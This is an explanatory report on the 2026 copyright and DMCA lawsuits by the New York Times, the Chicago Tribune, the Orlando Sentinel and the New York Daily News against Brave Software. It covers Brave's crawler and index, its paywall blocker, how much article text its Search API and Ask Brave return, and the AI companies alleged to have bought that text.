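# The 2026 newspaper lawsuits against Brave Software over AI scraping and ad replacement

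## The two lawsuits and the companies involved

On 2 November 2026, four American newspapers sued Brave Software, a San Francisco company that makes a web browser and a search engine, in the federal trial court in Manhattan. The newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles, including subscriber-only ones, into a search index and selling the text to companies that build AI systems. They also say that one of the browser's settings lets people read subscriber-only articles for free, and that Brave earns money by blocking the newspapers' advertisements and selling its own. Brave says publicly that it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). No court has decided who is right.

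### The filings

The New York Times Company filed the first case, number 1:26-cv-09549, in the Southern District of New York. The publishers of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed the second, number 1:26-cv-09554, a few hours later, according to Stanciuc (2026), *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) gives the formal names of these three companies as Daily News, LP; Chicago Tribune Company, LLC; and Orlando Sentinel Communications Company, LLC. This report calls them "the Daily News publishers."

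The two complaints share most of their language, and Steven Lieberman of the Washington law firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck signed both, according to Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*. The Daily News publishers' complaint is 69 pages long, according to Katz (2026), in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*. In both complaints, the newspapers liken Brave to a burglar and to "an AI 'fence' that sells stolen content", and describe the AI companies that buy from Brave as knowing receivers of stolen goods.

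Brave is the only defendant in both cases. Both complaints identify the same five AI companies as Brave customers: Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere. Because the newspapers have not sued these companies, a judgment against Brave could not order any of them to pay. What the companies did with the text still matters to the outcome, since two of the newspapers' claims depend on infringement by someone other than Brave.

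These plaintiffs have also sued AI companies directly. The Times and the Chicago Tribune, again represented by Lieberman's firm, brought separate suits against Perplexity in December 2025. Law360 covered those suits in *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity Over 'Verbatim' Outputs*. The three papers in the second Brave case are also plaintiffs in the consolidated litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news plaintiffs in that litigation asked on 4 September 2026 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, over more than 10.8 million works. The Brave suits instead target a supplier to AI companies. Lieberman said in a statement quoted by Stanciuc that AI companies are now afraid of being caught taking news from publishers, and that Brave sells them "a back door" to it. The complaints will need evidence to support this lawyer's account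 of other companies' motives.

### Brave and the newspapers

Brave advertises its search service as "the world's most complete non-Big Tech search engine", according to *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026). Many small search engines buy their results from Google or Microsoft, but Brave maintains its own catalogue of the web, the Brave Index. The newspapers say it contains more than 30 billion pages. Novaknown puts it at 40 billion in February 2026, nine months before the suits, so the complaints' figure is probably outdated or a cautious minimum.

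This index supplies the ordinary results on Brave Search and the material for Ask Brave, a feature that writes an answer to the user's question. Brave also rents the index to other companies through its Search API, which costs $5 per thousand searches, according to Novaknown. The browser is a separate product that earns its income from advertising. The newspapers estimate Brave's revenue in the year before the suits at more than $100 million, but that figure covers the whole company and does not show how much came from the API or from advertising.

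The Times is by far the largest plaintiff. Rijo, citing its complaint, reports more than 13 million paying subscribers at the end of June 2026 and between 50 and 100 million weekly users. The Times's suit also covers Wirecutter, a product review site it bought in 2016, and The Athletic, its sports publication. The newspapers argue that Brave's business could reduce what they earn from subscriptions, advertising and licences.

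The Times asserts "over 10 million registered, copyrighted works", which it lists in an exhibit. The Daily News publishers count by newspaper issue. The Daily News lists more than 9,000 registered issues containing more than 500,000 articles, the Chicago Tribune more than 15,000 issues with more than 1.2 million articles, and the Orlando Sentinel more than 8,500 issues with more than 400,000 articles. Rijo counts more than 32,500 issues in total, and the three publishers give a combined total of over 2 million articles.

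The 10 million in the first case and the 32,500 in the second count different units, so they don't show the relative size of the cases. The choice of unit can greatly affect damages, because copyright law lets a court award an amount within a fixed range for each infringed work. The lists show what the newspapers own and have registered, not how much Brave copied. The newspapers still have to prove which of those works ended up in the Brave Index and which of them Brave passed on.

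### How an article reaches an AI system

Suppose the Chicago Tribune publishes a story in the morning about a vote on bus fares, and at noon somebody asks an AI assistant what the new fare will be. The assistant's language model finished training months ago, so it contains nothing about the vote. The assistant can answer correctly only if other software finds the story, or one like it, and gives the model the text.

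The first piece of that software is a crawler, a program that automatically requests web pages, saves them and follows their links to other pages. By convention, website owners give crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt, which they place at a standard address on the site. The file lists crawlers by name, with the pages each may or may not fetch. An owner can also write one rule for all crawlers, but a blanket ban shuts out the search engines that bring readers unless the file makes exceptions for them.

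Crawlers can ignore the file, so many sites also run software that refuses requests from crawlers it recognises, often by the name a crawler sends when requesting a page. Both methods work best when the site owner knows the crawler's name. Stanciuc reports that the newspapers allege that Brave has never disclosed a name for its crawler and that publishers therefore cannot single it out.

The crawler feeds what it collects into a search index. No search engine could read billions of pages every time somebody typed a question, so it records beforehand which pages contain which words and how the pages relate to one another. This is similar to the index at the back of a book, except that a book's index gives only page numbers. The newspapers say the Brave Index also holds copies of the text itself, and they are suing over those copies.

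An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format that one company's software uses to send requests to another's. A person who uses Brave Search in a browser sees a page of headlines and links, each with a short excerpt from the linked page, called a snippet. When an AI company's software sends the same question to the Search API, it receives addresses, titles and excerpts as data it can process, so nobody has to view a results page or click a link. The length of the excerpts is therefore a central question of fact. The Times says that in one of its tests the API returned 1,291 of a story's 1,295 words.

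In the bus-fare example, the assistant's software now puts the excerpts and the user's question into the model's input, and the model writes its reply from the excerpts. This is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. CNN described the same arrangement when it sued Perplexity in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that CNN alleges Perplexity built a search index to feed CNN's journalism to language models in real time for use in their answers.

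In training, developers run an enormous amount of text through a model and gradually adjust its numerical settings until it predicts text well. The finished model does not look the articles up again, although it may be able to reproduce parts of some of them. Grounding instead retrieves text for each answer and leaves the model's settings unchanged. Old articles work as well as new ones for training, but answering a question about this morning's vote requires this morning's article, which is also the one a newspaper most hopes to sell.

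Training and grounding are easy to confuse when reading about these cases. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* summarised the accusation as one of selling training data. Brave, in marketing that Stanciuc quotes, describes the API as most commonly used "in training and grounding" some of the largest language models. According to a Brave blog post that the newspapers cite, Anthropic used the API to train Claude 2, one of its earlier models. Both uses are therefore in dispute, and a defence that succeeds for one may fail for the other.

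A paywall limits a site's articles to subscribers. Sites build paywalls in two main ways. In one, the server withholds the text until the reader logs in. In the other, the server sends the whole article to everyone, and a small program on the page hides the text from anyone who is not a subscriber. The second kind is weaker because the text has already reached the reader's computer, and a browser that does not run the program will display it. The newspapers say that Brave's browser has an optional setting, the paywall blocker, that opens subscriber-only articles to people who have not paid.

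### The five counts

A complaint divides its accusations into counts, each a separate legal claim that the plaintiff can win or lose independently. Rijo lists the same five in both cases:

1. Direct copyright infringement: Brave itself made unlicensed copies, first in building the index and then in delivering text through Ask Brave, the Search API and the browser.
2. Contributory copyright infringement: Brave encouraged its users and its AI customers to infringe, and supplied them with the means.
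3. Vicarious copyright infringement: Brave controls the products through which others infringe and profits from each API response.
4. Circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA): through the paywall blocker, Brave gets round the technical controls on the newspapers' articles and provides others with a tool for doing so.
5. Unjust enrichment under New York law: Brave keeps money that in fairness belongs to the newspapers when it blocks their advertisements and sells its own.

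Stanciuc attributes all five counts to the Daily News publishers but, relying on the legal news service MLex, mentions only copyright and DMCA claims for the Times. Rijo gives more detail and quotes a passage on unjust enrichment as appearing in both complaints, so the Times has very likely pleaded the fifth count too.

Brave could win on some counts and lose on others. The first three concern copying, and Brave's obvious defence to the first is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The fourth concerns bypassing technical access restrictions, and whether fair use excuses that is a separate question. The newspapers keep the fifth separate from copyright, stating that it "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their work. Brave could therefore persuade the court that its index is lawful and still face a trial about advertising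 revenue. The newspapers want damages, that revenue and an injunction, a court order that would make Brave stop. They have demanded a jury trial in both cases.

### Where the cases stand

Both cases were still pending on 4 December 2026, when TheWrap published *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (2026). The article covered a third dispute, in California, between Brave and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The two companies told the court on 2 December that they had agreed to dismiss their claims with prejudice, meaning that neither can bring the same claims again. The agreement does not bind the Times or the Daily News publishers, who took no part in it and can continue their suits.

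The New York cases have barely begun. News reports up to 4 December do not appear to name a judge for either one, and they do not mention when Brave was served, when its answer is due or any motion by either side. This is normal so early in a case, since federal rules give a plaintiff 90 days to serve a complaint, which here runs to about the end of January 2027. A defendant then has 21 days to respond, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal service.

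There is no report that the court has joined the two cases. It could treat them as related, which would put both before one judge as separate suits, or consolidate them and handle some or all of the proceedings as one. The nearest precedent is the suits against Perplexity, which involve the same law firm and two of the same newspapers. Judge Loretta Preska accepted those as related within a month of filing, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In SDNY, Judge Preska deems as related NYT, Chicago Tribune suits* (2025). The two Brave complaints share a defendant, a filing date and most of their wording, so they seem good candidates for the same treatment, though this is a guess.

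Brave's first substantive response will be either an answer, which admits or denies each allegation, or a motion to dismiss. If Brave moves to dismiss, the judge will assume the newspapers' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The two sides gather evidence later, during discovery, when the newspapers can demand Brave's crawling records and its contracts with AI companies, and Brave can ask how the newspapers ran their tests.

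## How Brave collects newspaper pages

Brave's crawling records should eventually show how each newspaper article entered the Brave Index. For now, the best guide is what Brave has written on its help pages, on its blog and in an earlier lawsuit. Brave is fairly open about how it finds and fetches pages, but says much less about how much of each page it keeps or what its crawler receives when it requests a paywalled article.

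### From a published article to a stored copy

Before Brave can copy the bus-fare story, it needs the story's web address. Its crawler can find the address by fetching the Chicago Tribune's home page and following the links. Brave also learns addresses from people who use its browser, through an optional programme called the Web Discovery Project.

According to Brave's *What is the Web Discovery Project?*, a participant's browser sends Brave some of the web addresses they visit, the time spent on each page, and metadata such as the page's title and author. It also sends some of the searches they type into certain other search engines, along with any result they click. Brave says the browser never sends the content of a page.

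An address qualifies only if at least 20 different people have visited it and the page looks the same to all of them, which excludes pages behind a log-in. A story with few readers may never qualify, although the crawler can still reach it through links. By Brave's account, a subscriber who reads a Tribune article can reveal at most that the article exists. The newspapers have good reason to check this, because a subscriber's browser holds the full text and would be an obvious source of a leak. Brave has published the programme's code, so the newspapers' experts can examine it.

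*Helpful Info & FAQ for Brave Users*, a guide on Brave's community forum, gives the programme a larger role. It says site owners cannot submit a site directly, and that a site enters the index after enough participants have visited it and Brave's staff have checked it. But the guide probably overstates how much depends on users, because Brave (2026) says in a blog post of 24 February that user contributions work alongside daily crawls.

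Once the crawler has the address, it requests the page and receives HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. This code normally includes the article's text. Brave's software analyses the page and adds it to the index. In the complaint that opened its first case against News Corp, Brave (2025) described indexing as collecting "content and information to store in a central database".

That wording leaves open whether Brave keeps whole articles or only parts of them. News Corp alleges in its *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) that Brave stored full copies of its article pages to choose excerpts from later. It alleges this "upon information and belief", the usual phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

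Another Brave blog post from February 2026 gives the allegation some support. When a customer uses a newer feature of the Search API, Brave's software finds the most relevant pages, breaks their "raw HTML content" into chunks and ranks the chunks. Brave says that in nine out of ten requests this adds less than 130 milliseconds to an ordinary search. Downloading the pages again from several newspapers would usually take longer, so Brave probably keeps the HTML, or something close to it, on its own machines. The stored version might be trimmed, but confirming that would require inspecting the database.

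Brave also has to keep its copies up to date, and says it adds or refreshes more than 100 million pages a day. At 100 million a day, one full pass through the 40 billion pages in its index would take 400 days, so Brave must visit some pages far more often than others. News sites are surely among them, since Brave promises "extensive coverage of recent events" in its *FAQ* for API customers. But an old article might go months without a refresh. If the Tribune left its bus-fare story free for a day and then put it behind the paywall, Brave could still have the free version.

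Published figures for the size of the index differ mainly because the index has grown. An undated Brave page comparing search APIs gives "over 30 billion pages". The page probably dates from mid-2025, since it discusses Microsoft's plan, announced in May 2025, to retire a rival service that August. PPC Land's *Brave Search gains a spot on Chrome's engine list*, from 2026, cites earlier company disclosures of more than 35 billion. Brave gave the 40 billion figure in its post of 24 February 2026.

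The newspapers' figure of more than 30 billion may well come from the undated page, which also contains the line about "training and grounding" that they quote. All these totals come from Brave, and none shows how many newspaper articles the index holds.

### Why the crawler's missing name matters

Browsers and crawlers normally send a short label, called a user agent, when they request a page. Google's main search crawler uses the name Googlebot, but Brave's crawler has no name of its own. In the forum thread *Is Bravebot Masquerading as Googlebot?*, the user koihic.miyaji asked whether Brave's crawler had ever posed as Google's. Josep Pujol, Brave's chief of search, replied that Brave uses no other company's user agent. He said it uses "standard end-user user-agents", meaning the labels that ordinary browsers send. On the Tribune's server, a request from Brave would look much like one from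 a reader.

Suppose the Tribune wants Google to list its articles and wants every other crawler to stay away. Its robots.txt file could read:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

As Google explains in its documentation, the "User-agent" line identifies the crawler to which the rules below it apply. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name, and the single slash stands for the whole site. Googlebot may therefore fetch everything. Perplexity's crawler may fetch nothing, and neither may any crawler the Tribune has never heard of. (The line for Perplexity is redundant here, but it would matter if the Tribune later relaxed the general ban.)

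Brave says on its help page for site owners that it will not crawl a page that Googlebot may not crawl. It also says that it gives its crawler no distinct user agent because it must avoid "discrimination from websites that allow only Google to crawl them". A crawler without a name would seem to fall under the asterisk. Brave does not say outright that it disregards the asterisk, but its reason makes sense only if it crawls sites like this one, in effect treating permission given to Google as permission for itself.

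If the Tribune added a rule against "Bravebot", it would probably have no effect. Botcrawl, a directory of crawlers, lists that name but classes it as unverified because Brave does not advertise it.

Blocking Googlebot would keep Brave out, if Brave keeps its word, but the Tribune would lose most of its search traffic to exclude a company that sends it very little. Google warns that blocking Googlebot affects Google Search, Google News and several other products. In its 2025 complaint, Brave put Google's share of the search market at nearly 90% and its own at less than 1%.

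Brave also recommends another way to remove a page from its results, a "noindex" tag that the owner adds to the page to tell search engines not to list it. Brave says it obeys the tag once its crawler has fetched the page again, and owners can request a new fetch. But a general noindex tag applies to every search engine, so, like the other method, it doesn't let a newspaper leave Brave's results while staying in Google's.

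Publishers can let Googlebot crawl their sites for search while using a separate name in robots.txt, Google-Extended, to manage whether Google uses those sites to improve its Gemini products. Brave's published rule refers only to Googlebot, and Brave's single index serves both its search users and AI companies. A newspaper that lets Google use its pages for search but not for AI therefore has no equivalent way to limit Brave.

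### Brave's reasons and the publishers' answer

Brave argues that making its crawler identify itself would hurt competition. Some site owners allow Google's crawler and block all others, so a small search engine that identified itself would lose those sites, its results would get worse, and Google would be even harder to challenge. Pujol made a more practical argument in a reply quoted in the forum thread, writing that Brave lacked the resources to contact every owner who chose, "rightfully or not", to discriminate in this way.

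The publishers respond that the decision to allow crawling is theirs. News Corp says a lawful search engine crawls in a way that lets owners block it, but Brave "masks its web crawlers". Times spokesperson Graham James told Reuters that Brave had ignored repeated requests to stop using the paper's articles, Stanciuc reports.

Brave's argument is fairly strong when a site owner blocked all unfamiliar crawlers years ago without thinking about Brave, but much weaker when a newspaper knows who Brave is and wants to keep it out. Brave could accommodate both by copying Google-Extended, a name that exists only in robots.txt and that Google does not send when it requests pages. Brave could publish a similar name for owners to block, while its crawler kept using ordinary browser labels. Some large sites would probably block it, which would make Brave's index worse.

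News Corp believes that Brave began removing its domains from search results in about March 2025, after News Corp sent Brave a cease-and-desist letter. If that is right, Brave can exclude a publisher when it wants to, even without a crawler name. Whether Brave needs a publisher's permission depends largely on fair use.

### How subscriber-only text could enter the index

In the same 2025 complaint, Brave told the court that it indexes only what a provider "has made available to all internet users" and "never accesses or indexes" content behind a paywall or log-in. The newspapers allege that Brave has copied subscriber-only articles into its index. Both sides could believe what they say, because a crawler can receive an article that is closed to readers.

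How much of an article a crawler can collect depends heavily on the kind of paywall. If the Tribune's server enforces the paywall, a crawler without an account gets only the headline and perhaps the opening paragraphs. It would need a subscriber's credentials or a flaw in the site's security to get the rest.

When a paywall works only in the reader's browser, the crawler receives the full article without having to bypass the paywall or even detect it. Brave could then argue that the newspaper had made the text available to everyone, and the newspaper could reply that it had clearly reserved the article for subscribers. A similar problem arises when a site gives each visitor a few free articles, because a crawler that keeps no record of its earlier visits may look like a new reader every time.

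Some publishers show readers a paywall but send full articles to search crawlers, so that search engines can match queries to words deep in a story. Brave's crawler could receive the full article if a site mistook it for Googlebot. Google warns that other crawlers often imitate Googlebot's user agent, but Pujol has said that Brave doesn't use another company's label. If that is accurate, a copied user agent would not be the cause of such a mistake.

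The text may also come from copies elsewhere on the web. Newspapers license stories to other sites, and readers paste articles into forums and personal pages, so a crawler that never visited the Tribune's site could still collect a Tribune story from a free copy. Similarly, News Corp alleges that after Brave stopped crawling its sites in about March 2025, Brave kept copying its articles from other places on the web. That allegation, too, rests on information and belief.

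Early in the 2025 complaint, Brave says it never indexes content that a provider "places behind a paywall", but later it says "places only behind a paywall". The later wording, unlike the earlier one, would allow Brave to index a subscriber-only article that the publisher had also made available free elsewhere. Neither version clearly covers a copy that a third party posted without permission.

It is less clear which of these routes the New York newspapers mean. Katz reports that they accuse Brave of copying articles and bypassing paywalls. Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026) says they accuse Brave of helping users get past paywalls, which concerns the browser's paywall blocker and what a reader sees on screen. Neither account explains how subscriber-only text got into the index. News Corp alleges copying from other sites in the California case. On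 the public evidence, hidden text in the page, free-article allowances and special versions for search crawlers are only possibilities.

### What evidence would decide the paywall dispute

Brave's statement is limited as proof because it comes from a complaint, which, like the newspapers' complaints, sets out one party's allegations. The parties dropped that first case in June 2025, before any court tested those allegations. The complaint also describes Brave's practices in March 2025, 20 months before the New York suits.

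Brave's stored copies would be the most direct evidence. If Brave recorded the address and time of each fetch, the newspapers could identify articles that were subscriber-only at the time and see how much of their text Brave held. An address on another site would suggest that Brave had found a free copy. If Brave had instead fetched the full text from the newspaper's own site, that would contradict its statement, unless the site sent the full text to anyone who requested the page.

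To find that out, the newspapers would need their own server records, which could show what they sent in reply. But Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself by name, so its requests look like those of ordinary readers. The newspapers could pick them out if they knew the internet addresses the crawler uses. News Corp demanded those addresses in February 2025, along with the crawler's user agents, and the newspapers can now ask for them in discovery.

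The newspapers could also run an experiment by publishing an article with a different unusual phrase in each of three places: text that the server sends only to logged-in subscribers, text that the browser hides, and the version for Googlebot. Whichever phrase later appeared in Brave's results would show how Brave had obtained the text, provided nobody had copied the article elsewhere.

The tests the publishers have described so far are less conclusive on this point. The Times says the Search API returned nearly all of one story. To contradict Brave's paywall statement, the Times would also have to show that the story was subscriber-only when Brave fetched it and that no free copy was available. News Corp reports about 120 words copied verbatim from a Wall Street Journal article, which could all have come from a free preview.

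## What the Search API and Ask Brave return

Brave sells several products that draw on the same index but return very different amounts of text. An ordinary search result contains a sentence or two from each page, while the newest API product can return thousands of words from a single page. The newspapers report that Brave returned nearly all of one article and a large part of another. How much that proves depends on which product they tested and which queries they used.

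### One question, step by step

To answer the question about the new bus fare, an AI assistant's software would probably use LLM (large language model) Context, which Brave added to the Search API on 6 February 2026. Brave's *Service APIs* documentation explains how LLM Context works.

The software first sends a query of up to 75 words, such as "new Chicago bus fare". It can restrict the search to recent pages or certain websites and limit how much text comes back. However, LLM Context "does not fetch a URL you name".

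Brave's software searches the Brave Index and takes the best matches, 20 by default. It then ranks chunks of those pages by relevance to the query and adds the highest-ranked ones to the response until it reaches the size limit. A query about the fare would therefore favour different paragraphs of a story than a query about how each board member voted.

Brave sets the limits in tokens, the units in which language models process text, which average about three-quarters of an English word. By default, a response holds up to 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words), with at most 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) from any one page. Customers can raise the limits to 32,768 tokens per response and 8,192 per page. Most news stories are shorter than 3,000 words, so even the default limits leave room for a complete article.

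For each page, the customer gets the address, the title and the chosen chunks. An invented response to the bus-fare query, much simplified, might look like this:

```
Title:    Bus fares to rise in January after board vote
Address:  (the story's page on the Chicago Tribune's site)
Chunk 1:  "A single ride will cost $2.75 from January 1 ..."
Chunk 2:  "Riders who transfer within two hours will pay ..."
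```

Since 31 July 2026, customers have also been able to ask when Brave's index last fetched the page. The fetch time and the address are part of the evidence the newspapers need in the dispute over subscriber-only articles, and they could collect both as paying customers, without waiting for discovery.

### The products and their prices

In March 2023, Brave introduced the Summarizer, which placed a short AI-written answer above the ordinary results on Brave Search. It launched the Search API in May 2023. By February 2025, according to News Corp, the API had a cheaper tier called Data for Search, with ordinary snippets, and a more expensive one called Data for AI, which added the Summarizer and longer excerpts that Brave called "extra-alternate snippets".

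On 5 August 2025 Brave launched AI Grounding, which it now calls Answers. Customers send a question and receive a finished answer, so the service suits those who don't want to run a language model themselves. It also powers Ask Brave, according to the Answers page in Brave's *Service APIs* documentation. Answers normally runs one search per question, but a slower research mode can run up to 50 searches and take up to five minutes.

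An undated Brave price list from before the February 2026 changes shows what customers paid for each kind of use. Where the table gives two prices, customers who paid the higher one got faster access and unlimited requests.

| Plan | What the customer received | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Search | Ordinary search results | $3 or $5 |
| Data for AI | The same, plus extra-alternate snippets and permission to use results for AI inference | $5 or $9 |
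| Data with Storage Rights | The features of Data for Search, plus permission to keep the results | $26 or $45 |
| AI Grounding | Finished answers | $4, plus $5 per million tokens read or written |

"Inference" here means running a finished model to produce answers, so the Data for AI plan covered grounding.

In February 2026 Brave reduced its main plans to two, Search and Answers. Search costs $5 per thousand requests and includes LLM Context. Answers kept the AI Grounding price. An AI company on the public Search plan pays half a cent for a response that may contain text from 20 pages.

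### Permission to keep the text

An AI company needs a page's text for a few seconds to ground an answer, but it has to collect and keep text to train a model. Brave's older plans followed this distinction. Brave told customers in an earlier FAQ that only the storage-rights plan let them keep what the API returned, and it directed anyone who wanted to train AI models to that plan.

Customers paid roughly nine times as much for results they could store as for the same results without storage rights. The plan's listed features do not include extra-alternate snippets, so a customer that paid to train on Brave's results may have received only ordinary snippets. News Corp instead describes storage rights as a premium addition to the longer excerpts. Individual contracts would show which description is correct for a particular customer.

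Brave was selling its own permission, not a publisher's. The same FAQ warned that the API "does not grant any rights to third-party content". News Corp quotes Pujol, Brave's chief of search, telling a journalist in July 2023 that customers were buying rights to "the output of the API request". News Corp calls this a sleight of hand, because the output consists largely of article text. The rights Pujol described do have a practical effect, since Brave can't object when a customer stores the results. But a customer that kept a Tribune article would still need the Tribune's permission or a legal defence.

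In *Data w/ Storage Rights TOS* on Brave's forum, a potential buyer, oumi-balerion, asked whether a team could train a model on the web pages it received and release that model publicly, because the terms of service did not explain what the plan allowed.

Brave's *Getting started* page lists the current public prices but no storage-rights plan. It does offer custom terms to large customers, so Brave may still sell storage rights privately. Brave has not always kept grounding and training separate in its marketing. According to Novaknown, Brave listed "train foundation models" among the uses of AI Grounding when it launched the product.

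### The Times's test of the API

Rijo, citing the complaint, reports that the Times's result contained 1,291 of a story's 1,295 words, or 99.7%. News coverage does not appear to identify the query, settings, test date or API product, though the complaint or its exhibits may.

LLM Context is the most likely source of the text. A 1,295-word article comes to roughly 1,700 tokens, well within the default limit for one page. An older version of the documentation, Brave's *AI Search*, also set a default cap of 50 chunks per page, which would rarely have cut an article short. But if the Times ran its test before February 2026, LLM Context was not yet on sale, and the text must have come from something else.

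How much of an article the API returns could depend heavily on the query. If the Times searched for the article's headline and restricted the search to its own website, most of the article would count as relevant, and no other newspaper's story would compete for space. A customer can also switch off the relevance filter, so that the API returns everything it has extracted, up to the size limit. A test like that would be good evidence that Brave had the article and that any customer could get it, but weak evidence of how often customers did.

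With an everyday question, more pages compete for the software's default allowance. If 20 pages shared it equally, each would get about 410 tokens, or some 300 words. But the software favours the most relevant text, and two pages at their individual limits would use up the whole allowance. A casual question about a subject that only one newspaper had covered in depth could therefore return that newspaper's entire story. The Times's result could be typical for exclusive reporting but unusual for news that every paper carries.

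One article can't show which of these is true. The Times could find out by choosing several hundred of its articles at random, writing the kinds of questions readers ask, running them with the default settings and measuring how much of each article came back. Brave could run the same experiment to defend itself. Neither could use the public API to repeat a test from before 31 July 2026, because Brave replaced the software that extracts text from pages on that date and has since retired the old version.

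Records of real queries would be better still, but they may be hard to get. Brave advertises "Zero Data Retention", under which it stores no record of customers' queries. If Brave's AI customers have used that option, they may hold the only records of what they asked for and received. None of them is a defendant in the Brave cases, so the newspapers would have to subpoena them.

### The shorter excerpts in the News Corp case

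According to News Corp's evidence, which concerns the API before March 2025, each extra-alternate snippet contained about 150 to 260 words copied verbatim, and Brave returned up to five snippets per search result. Five snippets of 260 words make 1,300 words, almost exactly the length of the Times's article.

This arithmetic does not explain the Times's result. Five excerpts could reproduce a 1,295-word story only if nearly all of them ran to the maximum length, with almost no overlaps or gaps. The Times may also have tested a later product with different limits.

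The examples for which News Corp gives word counts are much shorter. It reports about 215 words from a New York Post article and 140 from a Barron's article, besides the 120 from The Wall Street Journal. The last two are below the 150 words that News Corp gives as the lower end for a single snippet. It also says the API reproduced an entire New York Post article with minimal changes, but does not state that article's length. News Corp calls its examples the product's "ordinary output", but a few examples picked by one side in a lawsuit can't establish that.

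Brave gave a far lower figure in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025), which opened its first case against News Corp. It said it caps search snippets at 300 characters, or about 50 words. News Corp gives the same figure for traditional search snippets and says it doesn't object to search engines showing them.

The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if they describe different products. Brave's cap would apply to the Brave Search results page, and News Corp's figures to the longer excerpts sold to API customers. Brave's second complaint against News Corp, filed in May 2026, seems to make this distinction. News Corp's reply follows the complaint's headings, which place "Search Snippets" under the search engine and give the API its own section.

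Brave may instead have applied the 300-character cap to each extra snippet as well. Five of those would come to about 250 words per result, which is near the top of News Corp's range and long enough to cover all three of its measured examples. News Corp would then have mistaken the combined length of five snippets for the length of one. Its introduction gives this reading some support, since it describes the extra material as up to about 250 words, or five times a traditional snippet. The raw API responses would show which reading is correct.

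Brave still advertises extra snippets, "up to five more per result". If the cap applied to all of them, they could not have produced the Times's result, because 1,291 words would fill about 26 snippets of that size. In July 2026 News Corp alleged that Brave was delivering text from the Times and The Washington Post through both extra-alternate snippets and its AI answers. News Corp owns neither newspaper, so its allegation gives the Times's complaint some outside support, though News Corp was fighting Brave in court at the time.

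### The Ask Brave answer

In the newspapers' other test, Ask Brave's answer reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article, according to Novaknown. A language model produced this answer, and it copied the text when it could have summarised it.

Brave says Ask Brave combines LLM Context with Qwen3, a freely available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 is very unlikely to have memorised 1,200 words of an ordinary news story in training, so it almost certainly copied them from the text that Brave's software retrieved. The answer therefore suggests that LLM Context can pass along at least that much of one article.

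It is less clear whether ordinary users see similar answers. A verbatim answer of 1,200 words suggests that the tester asked for the article itself or something close to it, but the published reports do not appear to quote the question. Brave's documentation illustrates its pricing with an example answer of 300 tokens, about 225 words, which is probably closer to normal use. The reports also omit the Tribune article's full length, so the share that Ask Brave copied is unknown.

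Brave could fairly object that a result obtained by asking for an article is weak evidence of what people get when they ask questions. If the request was simple, the newspapers could reasonably reply that a reader who can get a subscriber-only story by typing its headline has less reason to subscribe, even if most users never try. The number of answers also matters, because Brave said in February 2026 that LLM Context was powering more than 22 million a day on Brave Search. If one in 100,000 of those answers reproduced most of an article, that would be about 220 articles a day. The real rate could be much higher or lower, and Brave is in the best position to measure it.

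### Which AI companies bought the text

The public evidence is much better for some of the five alleged customers than for others.

The evidence that customers used the Search API for training is strongest for Anthropic, because Brave said in a blog post that the company had used the API to train Claude 2. Bot Mutiny dates the post to November 2023 and quotes the stated aim of improving the model's answers when it works from retrieved text. Training a model to ground its answers better is still a training use for copyright purposes.

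Brave presumably knew who its customer was, although its post was also advertising. Claude 2 came out in July 2023, two months after the API, so the post describes a very early use of the API. The post does not show that the training data included any of the newspapers' articles, or that Anthropic was still buying from Brave in 2026.

To link Cohere and Mistral to the API, the Daily News publishers rely on Brave's website, where Brave says "the world's top AI labs" trust its API and lists both companies among them. News Corp also alleged, only on information and belief, that both were customers before 27 February 2025. Brave's statement is decent evidence that the two companies used the API. It doesn't specify which plan they chose, so it can't establish whether they used the results for grounding, for training or just for a trial.

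News Corp makes the same allegation about Perplexity. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's chief communications officer, told The Verge that the Times's suit contained "disinformation", but in the quoted remark he did not specify what was false or deny that Perplexity bought from Brave. Even if it did, tracing an article could be difficult, because a Times story in one of Perplexity's answers could have come from the search index that CNN alleges Perplexity built for itself.

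The case against xAI looks weakest so far. The newspapers name it, but published accounts of the complaints do not appear to include specific evidence that it was a customer. xAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Brave has also claimed that its API powers "the vast majority" of the world's largest AI companies. This makes the newspapers' list plausible but doesn't confirm any name on it. Brave's contracts and invoices should show what each customer bought and whether it paid for storage rights. A customer without those rights could still have saved the text in breach of Brave's terms, so the contracts alone would not prove that a company used the API only for grounding.

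### Revenue and growth

The Daily News publishers allege that Brave "has made more than $100 million by copying and reselling publishers' work". They estimate Brave's total revenue for a year, including advertising, at the same figure.

For the publishers' wording to hold, Brave would have to sell 20 billion requests at the public price of $5 per thousand to make $100 million, or about 55 million requests a day for a year. The real number of requests could be quite different, because large customers negotiate their own prices and storage rights used to cost far more. Still, it seems unlikely that all of the $100 million came from the API, and even the API's share would include payment for results from billions of pages that the newspapers don't own.

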